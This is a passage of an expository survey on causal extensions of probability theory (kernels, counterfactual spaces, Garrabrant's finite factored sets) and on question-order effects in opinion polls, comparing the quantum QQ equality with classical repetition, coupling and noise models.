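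The kernels can represent that last case without including air pressure, by recording that forcing one quantity does not change the other. A causal graph with only the mercury and the storm cannot represent it, because leaving out the arrow would make them independent, so the modeller has to add the common cause. Park and colleagues give the example of ice cream sales and shark attacks, which rise together without affecting each other. A graph needs the temperature, then perhaps the state of the economy, and whoever stops adding variables assumes that no further common causes exist. The kernels could even describe Cartwright's chemical factory, whose two products occur together although no third variable screens them off from each other.

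A causal space can express mutual influence as easily as one-way influence. In one example, if the government holds the supply of rice at 3 million tonnes, the price averages 4,500 won per kilogram. If it instead fixes the price at 6,000 won, farmers grow more and the supply averages 4 million tonnes. Such loops can be a problem for models built from equations, because the equations may have no solution or several. A causal space avoids this problem by specifying the distributions directly.

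Neither axiom involves time. A modeller who wants causes to precede effects labels the components with times and adds the condition that later components have no causal effect on earlier ones. Park and colleagues use Brownian motion as an example. If a particle starts at 0 and somebody forces it back to 0 at time 1, its earlier path keeps the same distribution, and the particle may have to jump. Learning that the particle *was* at 0 at time 1 instead makes large earlier excursions less likely. At time 0.5, the variance of the particle's position is 0.5 if it is forced to 0 and 0.25 if it is observed there.

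Continuous time is also difficult to represent with graphs. There is always a third moment between any two, so no earlier moment can be the immediate parent of a later one. Kernels avoid this problem because they do not require parents.

### Finer effects and second worlds

The kernels allow several definitions of a causal effect. A component has an *active* effect on an event if forcing it alone to some value changes the event's probability. It has *no* effect if forcing it never changes the probability, whatever other components are forced at the same time. It has a *dormant* effect if forcing it changes the probability only when other components are also forced. Suppose two switches are each up with probability 1/2, independently, and a lamp is on when exactly one of them is up. Forcing only the first switch up or down leaves the lamp on with probability 1/2. But if the second switch is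 held down, forcing the first one up makes the lamp certain to be on. The first switch therefore has a dormant effect on the lamp, which testing one switch at a time would miss.

These definitions apply to whole components. Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, extend them to particular values and events. They give the example of images and texts, where a single pixel or word rarely means much, but one might want to know the causes of an event such as "there is a cat in this image".

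The main example is a traveller who can buy insurance for 30 Swiss francs or risk paying 1,000 francs after an accident. Without intervention, the traveller has to pay 1,000 francs with probability 0.00625. Forcing the traveller to buy insurance reduces this to 0, and forcing the traveller to go without raises it to 0.015, so both interventions have an active effect. The effect can disappear in part of the population, such as trips without danger, where the probability is 0 with or without the intervention.

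One intervention can also change several things at once. Compulsory insurance raises the probability of a highly dangerous trip from 0.20 to 0.30. It increases the average payment by 8.45 francs but reduces its variance from about 6,245 to 0. A traveller who wants certainty and one who wants to save money could therefore judge the same causal effect differently.

Kernels describe each intervention separately, so they do not settle how the same patient would fare both with and without a drug. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) handles such questions by making each outcome a pair, with one part for the actual world and one for a counterfactual world. Without kernels, this is an ordinary probability space, in which the two worlds can be unrelated, always match, or fall anywhere in between. When the modeller adds kernels, a further axiom requires that an intervention in one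 world leave the probabilities of events in the other unchanged, though it may still change how the two worlds are related.

Consider a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. In their made-up tables, this has probability 0.17, and three similar questions have different answers:

| What happens in the other world | Probability that the student passes there |
| --- | --- |
| The student chooses freely whether to attend | 0.03 / 0.17, or about 0.18 |
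| The student turns out to have attended | 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20 |
| Somebody makes the student attend | 0.04 / 0.17, or about 0.24 |

The second answer uses only the joint distribution of the two worlds, while the third needs a kernel. In this framework, counterfactuals and interventions are mathematically separate additions to probability theory, whereas Pearl treats counterfactuals as a further level above interventions. But nobody can observe the same student in both worlds, so the modeller has to justify the joint probabilities in some other way. The pairs also have no built-in place in time, so the mathematics is the same whether the second world is a replay of the past or both worlds are possible futures.

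### An order inferred from independence

In the constructions so far, the modeller supplies the order or the effects. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) tries to infer an order from probabilities. Pearl's methods can sometimes do this too, but Garrabrant points out that they start with variables somebody has already chosen. One could instead consider every variable definable on the set of outcomes, but many of these would determine one another, and Pearl's methods handle that poorly without data from interventions.

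Garrabrant represents a variable by the way it divides the outcomes into groups, ignoring the names of its values. The mercury, for instance, divides the barometer's four outcomes into {both, only L} and {only S, neither}. Four definitions follow:

- A *factorisation* is a collection of variables, none of them constant, such that every choice of one value for each picks out exactly one outcome. The variables in it are its factors.
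- The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value.
- Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common.
- X is *before* Y if Y's history contains every factor in X's history, and *strictly before* Y if Y's history also contains something more.

A factored set is a set of outcomes with a factorisation, and its factors must be independent. Orthogonal variables are then also independent. Garrabrant's main theorem is that, more generally, two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are independent given the third under *every* distribution that makes the factors independent.

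For example, let X and Z be independent bits, with P(X=1) = 0.3 and P(Z=1) = 0.1. Let Y be X xor Z, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1.

| X | Z | Y | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.03 |

Y is 1 with probability 0.34. X and Y are dependent, because both are 1 with probability 0.27, while the product of their separate probabilities of being 1 is 0.102. Y and Z are also dependent, because both are 1 with probability 0.07, while the corresponding product is 0.034.

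A set of four outcomes has exactly four factorisations. One has a single factor that separates all four outcomes. The others have two factors each, which here are X and Y, Y and Z, or X and Z. Factors must be independent, so the first two pairs are ruled out because they are dependent in the table. With X and Z as the factors, the history of X is {X}, the history of Z is {Z}, and the history of Y is {X, Z}, so X and Z are both strictly before Y.

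The result also holds if these four outcomes are a coarse view of a larger factored set, as long as X and Z are orthogonal in it. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history must belong to the history of Y or of Z. X and Z have no factor in common, so every factor in X's history must belong to Y's. By the same argument, Y's history also contains Z's, so X is strictly before Y.

The weak point is the step from "independent" to "orthogonal". The factorisation with a single factor also fits the table, because one factor can have any distribution. It gives X, Y and Z the same history, so none is strictly before another, and the independence of X and Z becomes a coincidence of the probabilities. To exclude this factorisation, one has to assume that independence in the data never arises by such a coincidence. This genericity assumption plays the same role as faithfulness does for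 causal graphs.

Some simple cases violate the assumption. If Z is a fair coin, X is independent of both Y and Z. Under the assumption, X would then be orthogonal to Y, even though X's history would lie entirely inside Y's. That is possible only if X's history is empty, which would make X a constant. No factored set satisfies the assumption in this case, so the example works only with biased bits.

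Even with biased bits, a mechanism can produce the table in another order. Suppose a machine first sets Y to 1 with probability 0.34. It then sets X to 1 with probability 27/34 if Y is 1 and 1/22 if Y is 0, and finally computes Z from the two. All four probabilities are the same as before, but Y now comes first in time. The numbers 27/34 and 1/22 look contrived, and the assumption is in effect that such mechanisms are unlikely.

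### Whether this is time

Garrabrant shows that one can define the relation "before" without histories. X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. He considers it natural to interpret this relation as time, even outside the theory of factored sets.

But it differs from clock time. Anything computable from a variable counts as before it, so a temperature rounded to the nearest degree is before the exact temperature, although people take the reading first and round it afterwards. If the caretaker copies the barometer reading perfectly into a logbook the next day, the reading and the entry divide the outcomes in the same way, so neither is strictly before the other. Two independent events, such as a storm in 1900 and a coin toss today, have no order.

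The relation is better understood as an order of ingredients, in which X is before Y when everything that goes into X also goes into Y. This order often matches the order in time, because an effect commonly combines its cause with other, independent influences. It is also close to the meaning of an arrow in a causal graph, where Garrabrant takes "time" to correspond to a directed path. When the order of ingredients differs from the order in time, as with the rounded temperature, the theory uses the order of ingredients.

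### What each construction leaves to the modeller

| Construction | What it adds | What one can then state | What the modeller has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event trees (Shafer) | Branching situations | What must, may or cannot follow what | The branching, and how much detail to include |
| Causal spaces (Ortega) | An order on selected events | The effect of forcing an event | Which events to select |
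| Causal spaces (Park and colleagues) | A kernel for each group of components | The effect of forcing any components, including mutual effects | Every kernel that the axioms do not fix |
| Finite factored sets (Garrabrant) | A factorisation of the outcomes | Which variables go into which others | The assumption that independence is never accidental |

For the original barometer table, someone using Ortega's definition has to choose among 26 trees, and someone using kernels has to find four numbers. Garrabrant's method requires neither, but it gives no order for this table. The mercury and the storm are dependent, and neither is independent of whether the two agree. (The mercury falls and agrees with the storm with probability 0.24, while independence would require 0.30 × 0.88, or 0.264.) No other pair of variables on the four outcomes is independent unless one of them is constant. Only the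 factorisation with a single factor remains, and it puts neither the mercury nor the storm strictly before the other.

Because the kernels can be chosen freely, the number of distributions to specify grows exponentially with the number of components. With ten yes-or-no components, a researcher can leave each one alone, force it to "yes" or force it to "no", which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 distributions. With a causal graph, the researcher can derive all of them from ten mechanisms, on the assumption that forcing one variable leaves the other mechanisms intact. Park and colleagues accept that graphs and potential outcomes are easier to interpret, and expect them to be more useful in most situations where they apply. They also think these older frameworks are better at expressing the assumptions needed to estimate an effect from observations alone.

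## Question-order experiments and the quantum model, 2002 to 2014

Shafer, Ortega, Park and Garrabrant all kept Kolmogorov's events, which are sets, and added something to them. The psychologist Jerome Busemeyer, the communication researcher Zheng Wang and several colleagues more radically proposed replacing the sets with a different kind of event. Their evidence came from opinion polls, where the order of two questions often affects the answers.

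### The Clinton–Gore poll

On 6 and 7 September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they thought President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked them the same question about Vice President Al Gore. Half heard the question about Clinton first, and the other half heard the one about Gore first.

*Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects* (Moore, 2002) discusses how respondents rated the honesty of Clinton and Gore. When the question about Clinton came first, 50% said he was honest, compared with 57% when it came second. For Gore, the share fell from 68% when his question came first to 60% when it came second. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points when comparing answers to the first question and 3 points when comparing answers to the second.

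No respondent answered the questions in both orders, so the poll does not show that any individual changed an answer. But pollsters divide respondents at random in polls of this kind, so the two halves should have held similar opinions beforehand. The earlier question therefore most likely influenced the answers to the later one.

Some papers give Gore's figures in the same poll as 76% and 66%. The difference comes from people who had no definite opinion. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, kept only respondents who answered yes or no to both questions, which left 447 of the 509 people in the Clinton-first group and 432 of the 494 in the Gore-first group. With fewer people in the total, the share who said yes goes up. Gore's figures become 76.2% and 66.7%, and Clinton's become 53.5% and 58.8%. The order effect remains, although Clinton's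 gain shrinks from 7 points to about 5. These are the answers of the people they kept:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |

### Four types of order effect

Moore's review describes four types of order effect, defined by how the results for each question change when it is asked second instead of first. In a consistency effect, as with Clinton and Gore, the gap between the results for the two questions narrows. In a contrast effect, the gap widens. In an additive effect, the share saying yes rises for both questions, and in a subtractive effect, it falls for both. All the examples come from Gallup polls, and the percentages again leave out people without a definite answer.

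| Type | Question | Yes, in first place | Yes, in second place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Is Clinton honest? | 53% | 59% |
| | Is Gore honest? | 76% | 67% |
| Contrast | Is Newt Gingrich honest? | 48% | 41% |
| | Is Bob Dole honest? | 69% | 71% |
| Additive | Do many white people dislike black people? | 42% | 54% |
| | Do many black people dislike white people? | 46% | 56% |
| Subtractive | Should Pete Rose be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? | 66% | 54% |
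| | Should Shoeless Joe Jackson be eligible? | 48% | 36% |

Moore attributed the consistency effect to the public's belief that Clinton and Gore were alike. Someone who has just judged one has a standard for judging the other.

### The argument from commuting sets

Wang and Busemeyer argue that classical probability has trouble explaining results like these. If a yes to Clinton is one set of outcomes and a yes to Gore is another, the probability of two yeses should not depend on the order of the questions, because the intersection of two sets is the same in either order (the sets "commute"). In the poll, 49.0% said yes to both when Clinton came first and 56.3% when Gore did, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant.

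Busemeyer and Wang (2015) make the same argument about someone deciding whether a defendant is guilty and whether the defendant should be punished. They think the answer about guilt creates a context that changes the answer about punishment.

The argument assumes that the same set represents a yes to Clinton in both orders. A modeller could instead record the order of the questions in the outcome, as with the mercury and the storm. Wang and Busemeyer consider this option, using one event for "Clinton came first" and another for "Gore came first", and agree that the probability of two yeses can then differ between them. They object that such a model only redescribes the results, because it would have fitted any other pair of tables equally well. They object similarly to Markov models whose states include a memory of earlier answers, which can also produce order effects but don't require the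 effects to follow a pattern.

The careful version of the objection, then, is that classical probability can represent an order effect but predicts too little. Psychologists had modelled order effects classically for years. Atmanspacher and Römer, in *Order Effects in Sequential Measurements* (2012), mention Markov processes and Bayesian updating, and say that until recently every proposed model was of this kind. *Open Systems, Quantum Probability, and Logic for Quantum-like Modeling* makes the stronger claim that the classical formalism does not allow question order effects at all. Its short proof has the same gap, because it uses a single random variable for the answer about Clinton whether that question comes first or second.

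### Beliefs as arrows

Quantum theory has its own rules of probability, which John von Neumann set out as axioms in 1932. Busemeyer and Wang use these rules without the physics. They say their research is not concerned with whether the brain is a quantum computer. Wang told the news service Inside Science that behaviour that fits these rules could arise even in a brain whose circuits follow only classical physics.

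In the two-dimensional version, an arrow of length 1 on a sheet of paper represents a person's beliefs. Two lines at right angles through the base of the arrow represent the question about Clinton, one for "yes" and one for "no". A perpendicular from the arrow's tip meets the "yes" line at some distance from the base. This distance is the length of the arrow's projection onto the line, and its square is the probability of a yes. The probability of a no comes from the "no" line in the same way, and by Pythagoras's theorem the two probabilities add up to 1.

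In the model, answering a question changes a person's beliefs. After a yes, the arrow lies along the "yes" line, and the model stretches it back to length 1. The model therefore gives a probability of 1 that a person asked the same question again immediately will repeat the answer.

The question about Gore has its own pair of lines, rotated 45 degrees from Clinton's in Wang and Busemeyer's example. The arrow initially lies between the two "yes" lines, 33 degrees from Clinton's and 12 degrees from Gore's. Its projection has length 0.837 on Clinton's "yes" line and 0.979 on Gore's. Squaring these lengths gives the probability of a "yes" to each question when it is asked first, which is 0.70 for Clinton and 0.96 for Gore.

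Whichever answer the person gives to one question, the arrow then lies on the line for that answer, at 45 degrees to each line for the other question. The squared length of its projection onto each of those lines is 0.50, so both answers to the other question are equally likely.

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes to both | 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 | 0.96 × 0.50 = 0.48 |
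| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 | 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.02 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 | 0.96 × 0.50 = 0.48 |
| No to both | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 | 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.02 |
| All who say yes to Clinton | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| All who say yes to Gore | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Gore leads Clinton by 0.26 when each question comes first, and the lead disappears when each comes second. Wang and Busemeyer designed the example to show this narrowing. But Clinton's share falls from 0.70 to 0.50 in the example, whereas it rose in the poll, so the example shows a subtractive effect by Moore's definitions.

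A more serious problem with the two-dimensional model is that it requires the probability of a yes to Gore after a yes to Clinton to equal the probability of a yes to Clinton after a yes to Gore, because both depend only on the angle between the two "yes" lines. In the poll, the first probability is 92% and the second is 74%. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, checked this requirement and its consequences in 72 experiments. In 65 of them, they rejected models that represent each answer as a single line. The other seven showed no order effect to explain.

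Wang and Busemeyer present the two-dimensional version only as an illustration. Their general model allows any number of dimensions, and an answer can be a plane or a larger subspace. "Yes" to Clinton could then cover many more specific beliefs about him, and the two conditional probabilities no longer have to be equal.

### When order should not matter

The model also allows questions without order effects. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2015) describes a space with four axes, one for each combination of answers about Clinton and Gore. Both questions then use the same axes, and each combination has the same probability in either order. Such questions are called compatible, and for them the model gives the same results as a classical one.

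Wang and Busemeyer suggest that keeping the larger space in mind takes more effort, so people do it only for pairs of questions they have often considered together. Order effects should then appear mainly for unfamiliar pairs. They cite two field experiments, from the American presidential campaigns of 1988 and 1992, in which order effects on political issues shrank as the election approached. This fits their proposal, but it is weak evidence for the quantum model in particular, since on almost any theory people should be harder to influence as their opinions become firmer. Wang and Busemeyer admit that for now researchers can only guess in advance which questions are compatible.

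### Deriving the QQ equality

If the model could fit any result, it would be open to the objection that Wang and Busemeyer raise against classical models. They answer with the QQ ("quantum question") equality, which predicts that two yes-no questions receive matching answers equally often whichever is asked first.

For the proof, let A be the projection onto the "yes" answer to one question, and B the projection onto the "yes" answer to the other. BA means doing A and then B, and 1 is the operation that leaves every arrow unchanged. Projecting twice onto the same line or plane has the same effect as projecting once, so AA = A. The projection onto "no" for A's question is 1 − A, because it gives what remains of an arrow after its projection onto "yes" is subtracted.

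If S is the arrow, the probability of a yes to A followed by a yes to B is the squared length of BAS. That is the inner product of BAS with itself. A projection can move from one side of an inner product to the other, so this equals the inner product of S with ABBAS. Because BB = B, the middle simplifies, and the operation that gives the probability is ABA. In the same way, the operation for two noes is (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A). Multiplying it out gives

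(1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA − ABA.

Adding the operation for two yeses cancels the last term:

ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA.

Exchanging A and B leaves the right-hand side as it was. The probability of matching answers is therefore the same whichever question comes first.

The two parts of the sum can still change with the order of the questions, because ABA and BAB are usually different. If the share of people who say yes to both questions rises, the share who say no to both must fall by the same amount, and vice versa. In the two-dimensional example, the probabilities of matching answers are 0.35 + 0.15 with Clinton first and 0.48 + 0.02 with Gore first, so both sums are 0.50.

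The proof does not depend on the number of dimensions, the starting arrow or the angles. It also covers a population in which everyone has a different arrow and different lines, because an equality that holds for each person holds for the average. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) confirms that the equality holds for every quantum model built from projections in this way. Wang and Busemeyer stated the equality for differing answers, which is equivalent because the probabilities of matching and differing answers add up to 100%. They credit Gerd Niestegge with deriving the same property independently in 2008, while studying the axioms of quantum theory.

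The model also has an index of how similar two questions are, with a maximum of 1, which determines the direction and size of both order effects. Wang and Busemeyer estimate it at 0.840 from Clinton's change in the Gallup poll and at 0.842 from Gore's. With suitable values of the index, the model can produce all four of Moore's types. But a researcher has to estimate the index from the answers, so the model doesn't predict which type a new pair of questions will show. It does require the two estimates to agree, and this requirement is the QQ equality again.

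### Six data sets

Wang and Busemeyer first tested the equality on Moore's four polls and two laboratory experiments of their own. One repeated the questions about racial hostility, and the other asked about affirmative action for racial minorities and for women. The last column below gives the difference between the two percentages in standard errors. A difference above 1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

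| Questions | People | Matching answers, order shown | Matching answers, reverse order | Standard errors apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton, Gore | 879 | 77.9% | 77.5% | 0.1 |
| Gingrich, Dole | 814 | 59.7% | 59.4% | 0.1 |
| White hostility, black hostility | 945 | 82.1% | 80.2% | 0.7 |
| Rose, Jackson | 968 | 65.8% | 81.0% | 5.3 |
| White hostility, black hostility (laboratory) | 224 | 64.7% | 72.2% | 1.2 |
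| Affirmative action for minorities, for women (laboratory) | 224 | 79.7% | 84.0% | 0.8 |

The agreement for Clinton and Gore is very close. Answering yes to both questions was 7.3 points more common when Gore came first, and answering no to both was 7.6 points less common. The closeness is partly luck, because with samples of this size the two percentages could have differed by about 5 points without reaching significance. The laboratory experiments are much less informative. In the one on racial hostility, the percentages differ by nearly 8 points and still pass the test.

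The baseball poll is the clear failure, and Wang and Busemeyer say the model predicts it. The derivation assumes that only answering the first question changes a person's beliefs before the second. In this 1999 poll, the interviewers also explained each player's case just before asking about him. They said that Rose was ineligible for the Hall of Fame because of charges that he had gambled on baseball, and Jackson because of charges that he had taken money to help fix the 1919 World Series. Someone asked about Rose first therefore learned something new about Jackson before answering the second question.

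This is a good reason to expect a failure, and it follows from an assumption the proof needs. But the poll was more than ten years old by then, so its results were already known when the prediction was made. Setting the poll aside also leaves the six data sets without a fair test of the subtractive type.

### Seventy national surveys

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) reported a much larger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. They used 70 national surveys in the United States, with 651 to 3,006 participants each, and the two laboratory experiments. Of the surveys, 66 came from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, and dated from 2001 to 2011. The others were three of Moore's polls, excluding the one about baseball players, and an older Gallup survey about abortion.

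Busemeyer and Wang plot the results as 70 points. For each survey, they take the share of people who said yes to A and no to B when A came first, and subtract the share who gave the same answers when B came first. In the Clinton–Gore poll this is 4.5% − 2.5%, or about 2 percentage points. The same subtraction for people who said no to A and yes to B gives 17.7% − 19.9%, or about −2 percentage points. Under the QQ equality the two differences add up to zero, so every point should lie on a line through the origin with a slope of −1. The points lie close to this line, and the correlation between the two differences is −0.82.

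That is strong support for a prediction with no adjustable numbers, which is rare in psychology. Order effects that followed no rule would have scattered the points in every direction. Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014) reported that the equality held every time interviewers asked the two questions back to back and failed, as expected, in a survey where a third question came between them. Innovations Report's press release about the study, *Quantum theory reveals puzzling pattern in how people respond to some surveys*, gives the baseball poll as the exception, again because the interviewers supplied new information.

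More than half of the 70 surveys used one of only two pairs of questions. According to Boyer-Kassem and colleagues' list, 26 paired approval of the president with satisfaction about the state of the country, and 15 paired approval of the Republican leaders in Congress with approval of the Democratic leaders. Surveys without an order effect are a weak test of the equality because they satisfy it automatically.

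The results also support the equality more directly than they support the quantum model's arrows and projections. Busemeyer and Wang report that traditional anchoring-and-adjustment models, in which people start from one judgement and shift it too little, do not fit the 70 surveys. But any model that implied the equality would pass the same test, and other researchers later proposed classical models that imply it.

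### Asking again

The model also makes a prediction about people who hear the same question twice with a different one in between. In the two-dimensional example, suppose someone says yes to Clinton and then answers the question about Gore. The arrow now lies on one of Gore's lines, so if the interviewer asks about Clinton again, the person says yes with a probability of only 0.50. In a real interview, most people would presumably repeat their first answer.

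Khrennikov, Basieva, Busemeyer and colleagues (2014) showed in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* that, in general, the standard quantum model cannot describe people who stick to their answers and are also influenced by the order of the questions. They expect that for a large class of questions, people will repeat their first answer when asked again, whatever they answer in between. The model can guarantee this, but only in a way that rules out order effects.

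## Classical models of ordered answers, 2016 to 2026

After finding that the QQ equality held in national surveys, Wang and colleagues challenged other researchers to explain the pattern with a classical model. Several groups have since proposed candidates, while others denied that order effects had ever been a problem for classical probability.

### Four random variables

Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Maria Kon defend classical probability in *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables*. The argument from commuting sets uses one random variable for the answer about Clinton and one for the answer about Gore. Dzhafarov and Kon use four because they label each answer with its context, here the order of the questions.

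| | Answer about Clinton | Answer about Gore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton first | C₁ | G₂ |
| Gore first | C₂ | G₁ |

The people in each row answered both questions, so the two variables in a row have a joint distribution. Nobody answered in both orders, so C₁ and C₂ have no joint distribution, and the rules of probability do not link the two rows. Answering yes to both questions with Clinton first and answering yes to both with Gore first are therefore different events and need not be equally common.

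Dzhafarov and Kon compare question order to the interviewer's tone of voice. If a change of tone changed the answers, nobody would conclude that probability theory had failed. They also give a pair of questions for which an order effect is inevitable: "Is this the first question I am asking?" and "Is this the second question I am asking?" An attentive person says yes to both in one order and no to both in the other. The answers always match, so the pair even satisfies the QQ equality, although explaining it doesn't require quantum theory.

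Wang and Busemeyer considered a classical model that treats "Clinton came first" as a random event. Dzhafarov and Kon agree that this is awkward, since a researcher can choose the order without randomness. Treating the order as a label avoids the problem, because a label does not need a probability.

*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* still uses the older argument that order effects violate the classical rule that P(A ∩ B) equals P(B ∩ A). But there P(A ∩ B) stands for P(A) × P(B|A) when A is asked first, and P(B ∩ A) stands for P(B) × P(A|B) when B is asked first. The two products come from different experiments, so they are not probabilities of the same intersection.

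Dzhafarov and Kon regard classical probability as a language, like logic or set theory, and argue that no observation can contradict it. It does not predict the QQ equality, just as it does not predict how often a die lands on six. They credit Wang and Busemeyer with a remarkable discovery, but regard quantum theory as a special-purpose method for calculating probabilities, which researchers then compare with ordinary frequencies.

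### Imagining both orders at once

Four labelled variables can fit any two tables, so labelling alone does not explain the answers. Dzhafarov and Kon also compare the rows by asking what joint distribution the four answers could have had if everyone had answered in both orders. A hypothetical joint distribution that reproduces both tables is called a coupling.

Clinton's share of yeses in the poll differed by 5.3 points between the two orders, so in any coupling at least 5.3% of people must change their answer about him. For Gore the minimum is 9.5%. Dzhafarov and Kon call the answers noncontextual if a single coupling can reach both minimums. For two yes-no questions, this is possible exactly when the share of people who give both questions the same answer differs between the orders by no more than the sum of the two shifts. Here that share differs by 0.4 points and the sum is 14.8, so the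 answers are noncontextual.

When the QQ equality holds, the difference in matching rates is zero, so the answers pass the test. Survey answers that satisfy the equality are therefore never contextual in this sense, although some measurements on pairs of entangled particles are. The test is also much easier to satisfy than the equality. The baseball poll violated the equality, with matching rates that differ by 15.2 points, but it passes the test because the two shifts add up to about 24.

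Andrei Khrennikov, a mathematician who develops quantum models of cognition, made three objections in a 2019 commentary. He argued that putting all the contexts into a single probability space requires events that nobody can observe, such as "would say yes to Clinton if asked first and no if asked second" in the poll. He also pointed out that many couplings are possible, whereas a quantum model has a single definite state, and asked which coupling is the right one. Finally, he asked whether the influence of one question on the answers to another, which he called mental signalling, is a fundamental feature of thought or a flaw in the experiments.

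Dzhafarov and Kon respond that the contexts are observable, since the interviewer knows which question came first. They say no coupling is the right one, just as no factor of 12 is the true factor. A coupling describes what might have happened, and the quantum model gets its single state from further assumptions, which data could refute. Khrennikov says mental signalling may be fundamental, and Dzhafarov and Kon are convinced that it is.

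### Repeating the first answer

A very simple habit would explain why matching answers are equally common in both orders. Suppose that a respondent's second answer repeats the first with probability 0.4 and otherwise follows the respondent's own opinion. From Moore's first-place figures of 50% for Clinton and 68% for Gore, the model predicts these second-place results:

Clinton: 0.4 × 68% + 0.6 × 50% = 57.2%

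Gore: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 68% = 60.8%

The poll found 57% and 60%. The value 0.4 was chosen to fit, but one number accounts for two shifts.

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that this model always satisfies the equality. If opinions about the two men are independent, the predicted tables are:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
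| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes to both | 40.4% | 47.6% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| No to both | 29.6% | 22.4% |

The answers match 70% of the time in either order, and this result does not require independence. People who repeat themselves always give matching answers, and the others do so when their two opinions match, so the order does not change the overall percentage.

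The habit does have to be symmetric. If people repeated a yes with probability 0.5 and a no with probability 0.3, Kang's formula gives a difference between the two matching rates of

(0.5 − 0.3) × (0.68 − 0.50) = 0.036,

or 3.6 points. A poll the size of Gallup's would probably miss so small a violation.

The model's weakness is its prediction that each shift should be 0.4 times the difference between the two questions' first-place results, so a wider gap should mean a larger shift. Kang traces this objection to the supporting information of Wang and colleagues' 2014 study, which found almost no such relation in the surveys, with a correlation of 0.04. The same document shows that an anchoring-and-adjustment model can satisfy the equality only if its biases in the two orders are equal.

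In the model, repetition can only pull the two questions' results towards each other, but in Moore's poll about racial hostility each result was higher when its question came second. The model also predicts that each kind of mixed answer, such as yes to Clinton and no to Gore, is equally common in both orders. Sampling error aside, every survey should then sit at the origin of Busemeyer and Wang's plot, but the 70 surveys spread out along a line.

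A more flexible version may escape some of these objections. In *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* (2018), David Kellen and colleagues answer Wang and colleagues' challenge with a class of repeat-choice models that imply the QQ equality or make it very likely in advance. They report that these models account for the data about as well as the quantum model does. They also object that Wang and colleagues combined the data, which treats all respondents as alike. They find that, for some classical models, this assumption leads researchers to reject a correct model too often.

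If some people tend to repeat themselves and others don't, the shift depends only on the opinions of those who repeat. If those people thought equally well of both politicians, there would be no shift, even with an 18-point gap in the whole population. Differences between people could therefore hide the proportional relation, but they could not by themselves explain the poll on racial hostility, because simple repetition always moves the two results by equal amounts in opposite directions.

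### Noise in memory

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts explain biased judgements by random error. In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling instances and counting them, but misread each instance with a small probability d. An event with true probability P then gets an average estimate of

(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = d + (1 − 2d) × P.

With d = 0.1, a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.74, and a probability of 0.10 becomes 0.18.

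These errors cancel in some combinations of estimates. Classical probability requires P(A) + P(B) to equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). There are two estimates on each side, so both sides gain 2d and the equality still holds on average. Classical probability also requires P(A) to equal P(A and B) + P(A and not B). This equation has one estimate on the left and two on the right, so the right side is too large by d. Costello and Watts treat the QQ equality as another case in which biases cancel.

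*Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) cites Costello and Watts for the view that order effects result from classical probability with some noise. It offers a different classical model, based on Bayesian updating, with fewer adjustable parameters than the quantum models. Noise alone cannot explain order effects, because if people misread their memories at the same rate in both orders, the average answers are the same in both. The first question must also affect what people recall or how they read it.

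### Keeping an answer after another question

Khrennikov and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that the quantum model cannot combine order effects with stable answers to a repeated question. *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, from November 2025, still describes such stable answers as typical.

Sean Tull and Masanao Ozawa give a short proof in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*. Let A and B again be the projections onto "yes" for the two questions, with BA meaning A and then B. If a person who has said yes to both must say yes to A again, a further projection onto A changes nothing:

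ABA = BA

Reversing the order of the factors on both sides, which is allowed for projections, gives ABA = AB. So AB = BA, and the order of the questions has no effect. Tull and Ozawa extend the result to POVMs, a wider class of quantum measurements that allows blurred answers.

Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, asked whether people give the same answer when a question is repeated. They put 12 sets of issues to 325 participants, who answered one question, then another, and then the first again. They report that the results support the quantum model's prediction that the repeated answer is uncertain. This is evidence against perfect consistency, but it does not favour quantum models over every classical one, since a classical model can also allow respondents to change their minds between the first answer and the repeat.

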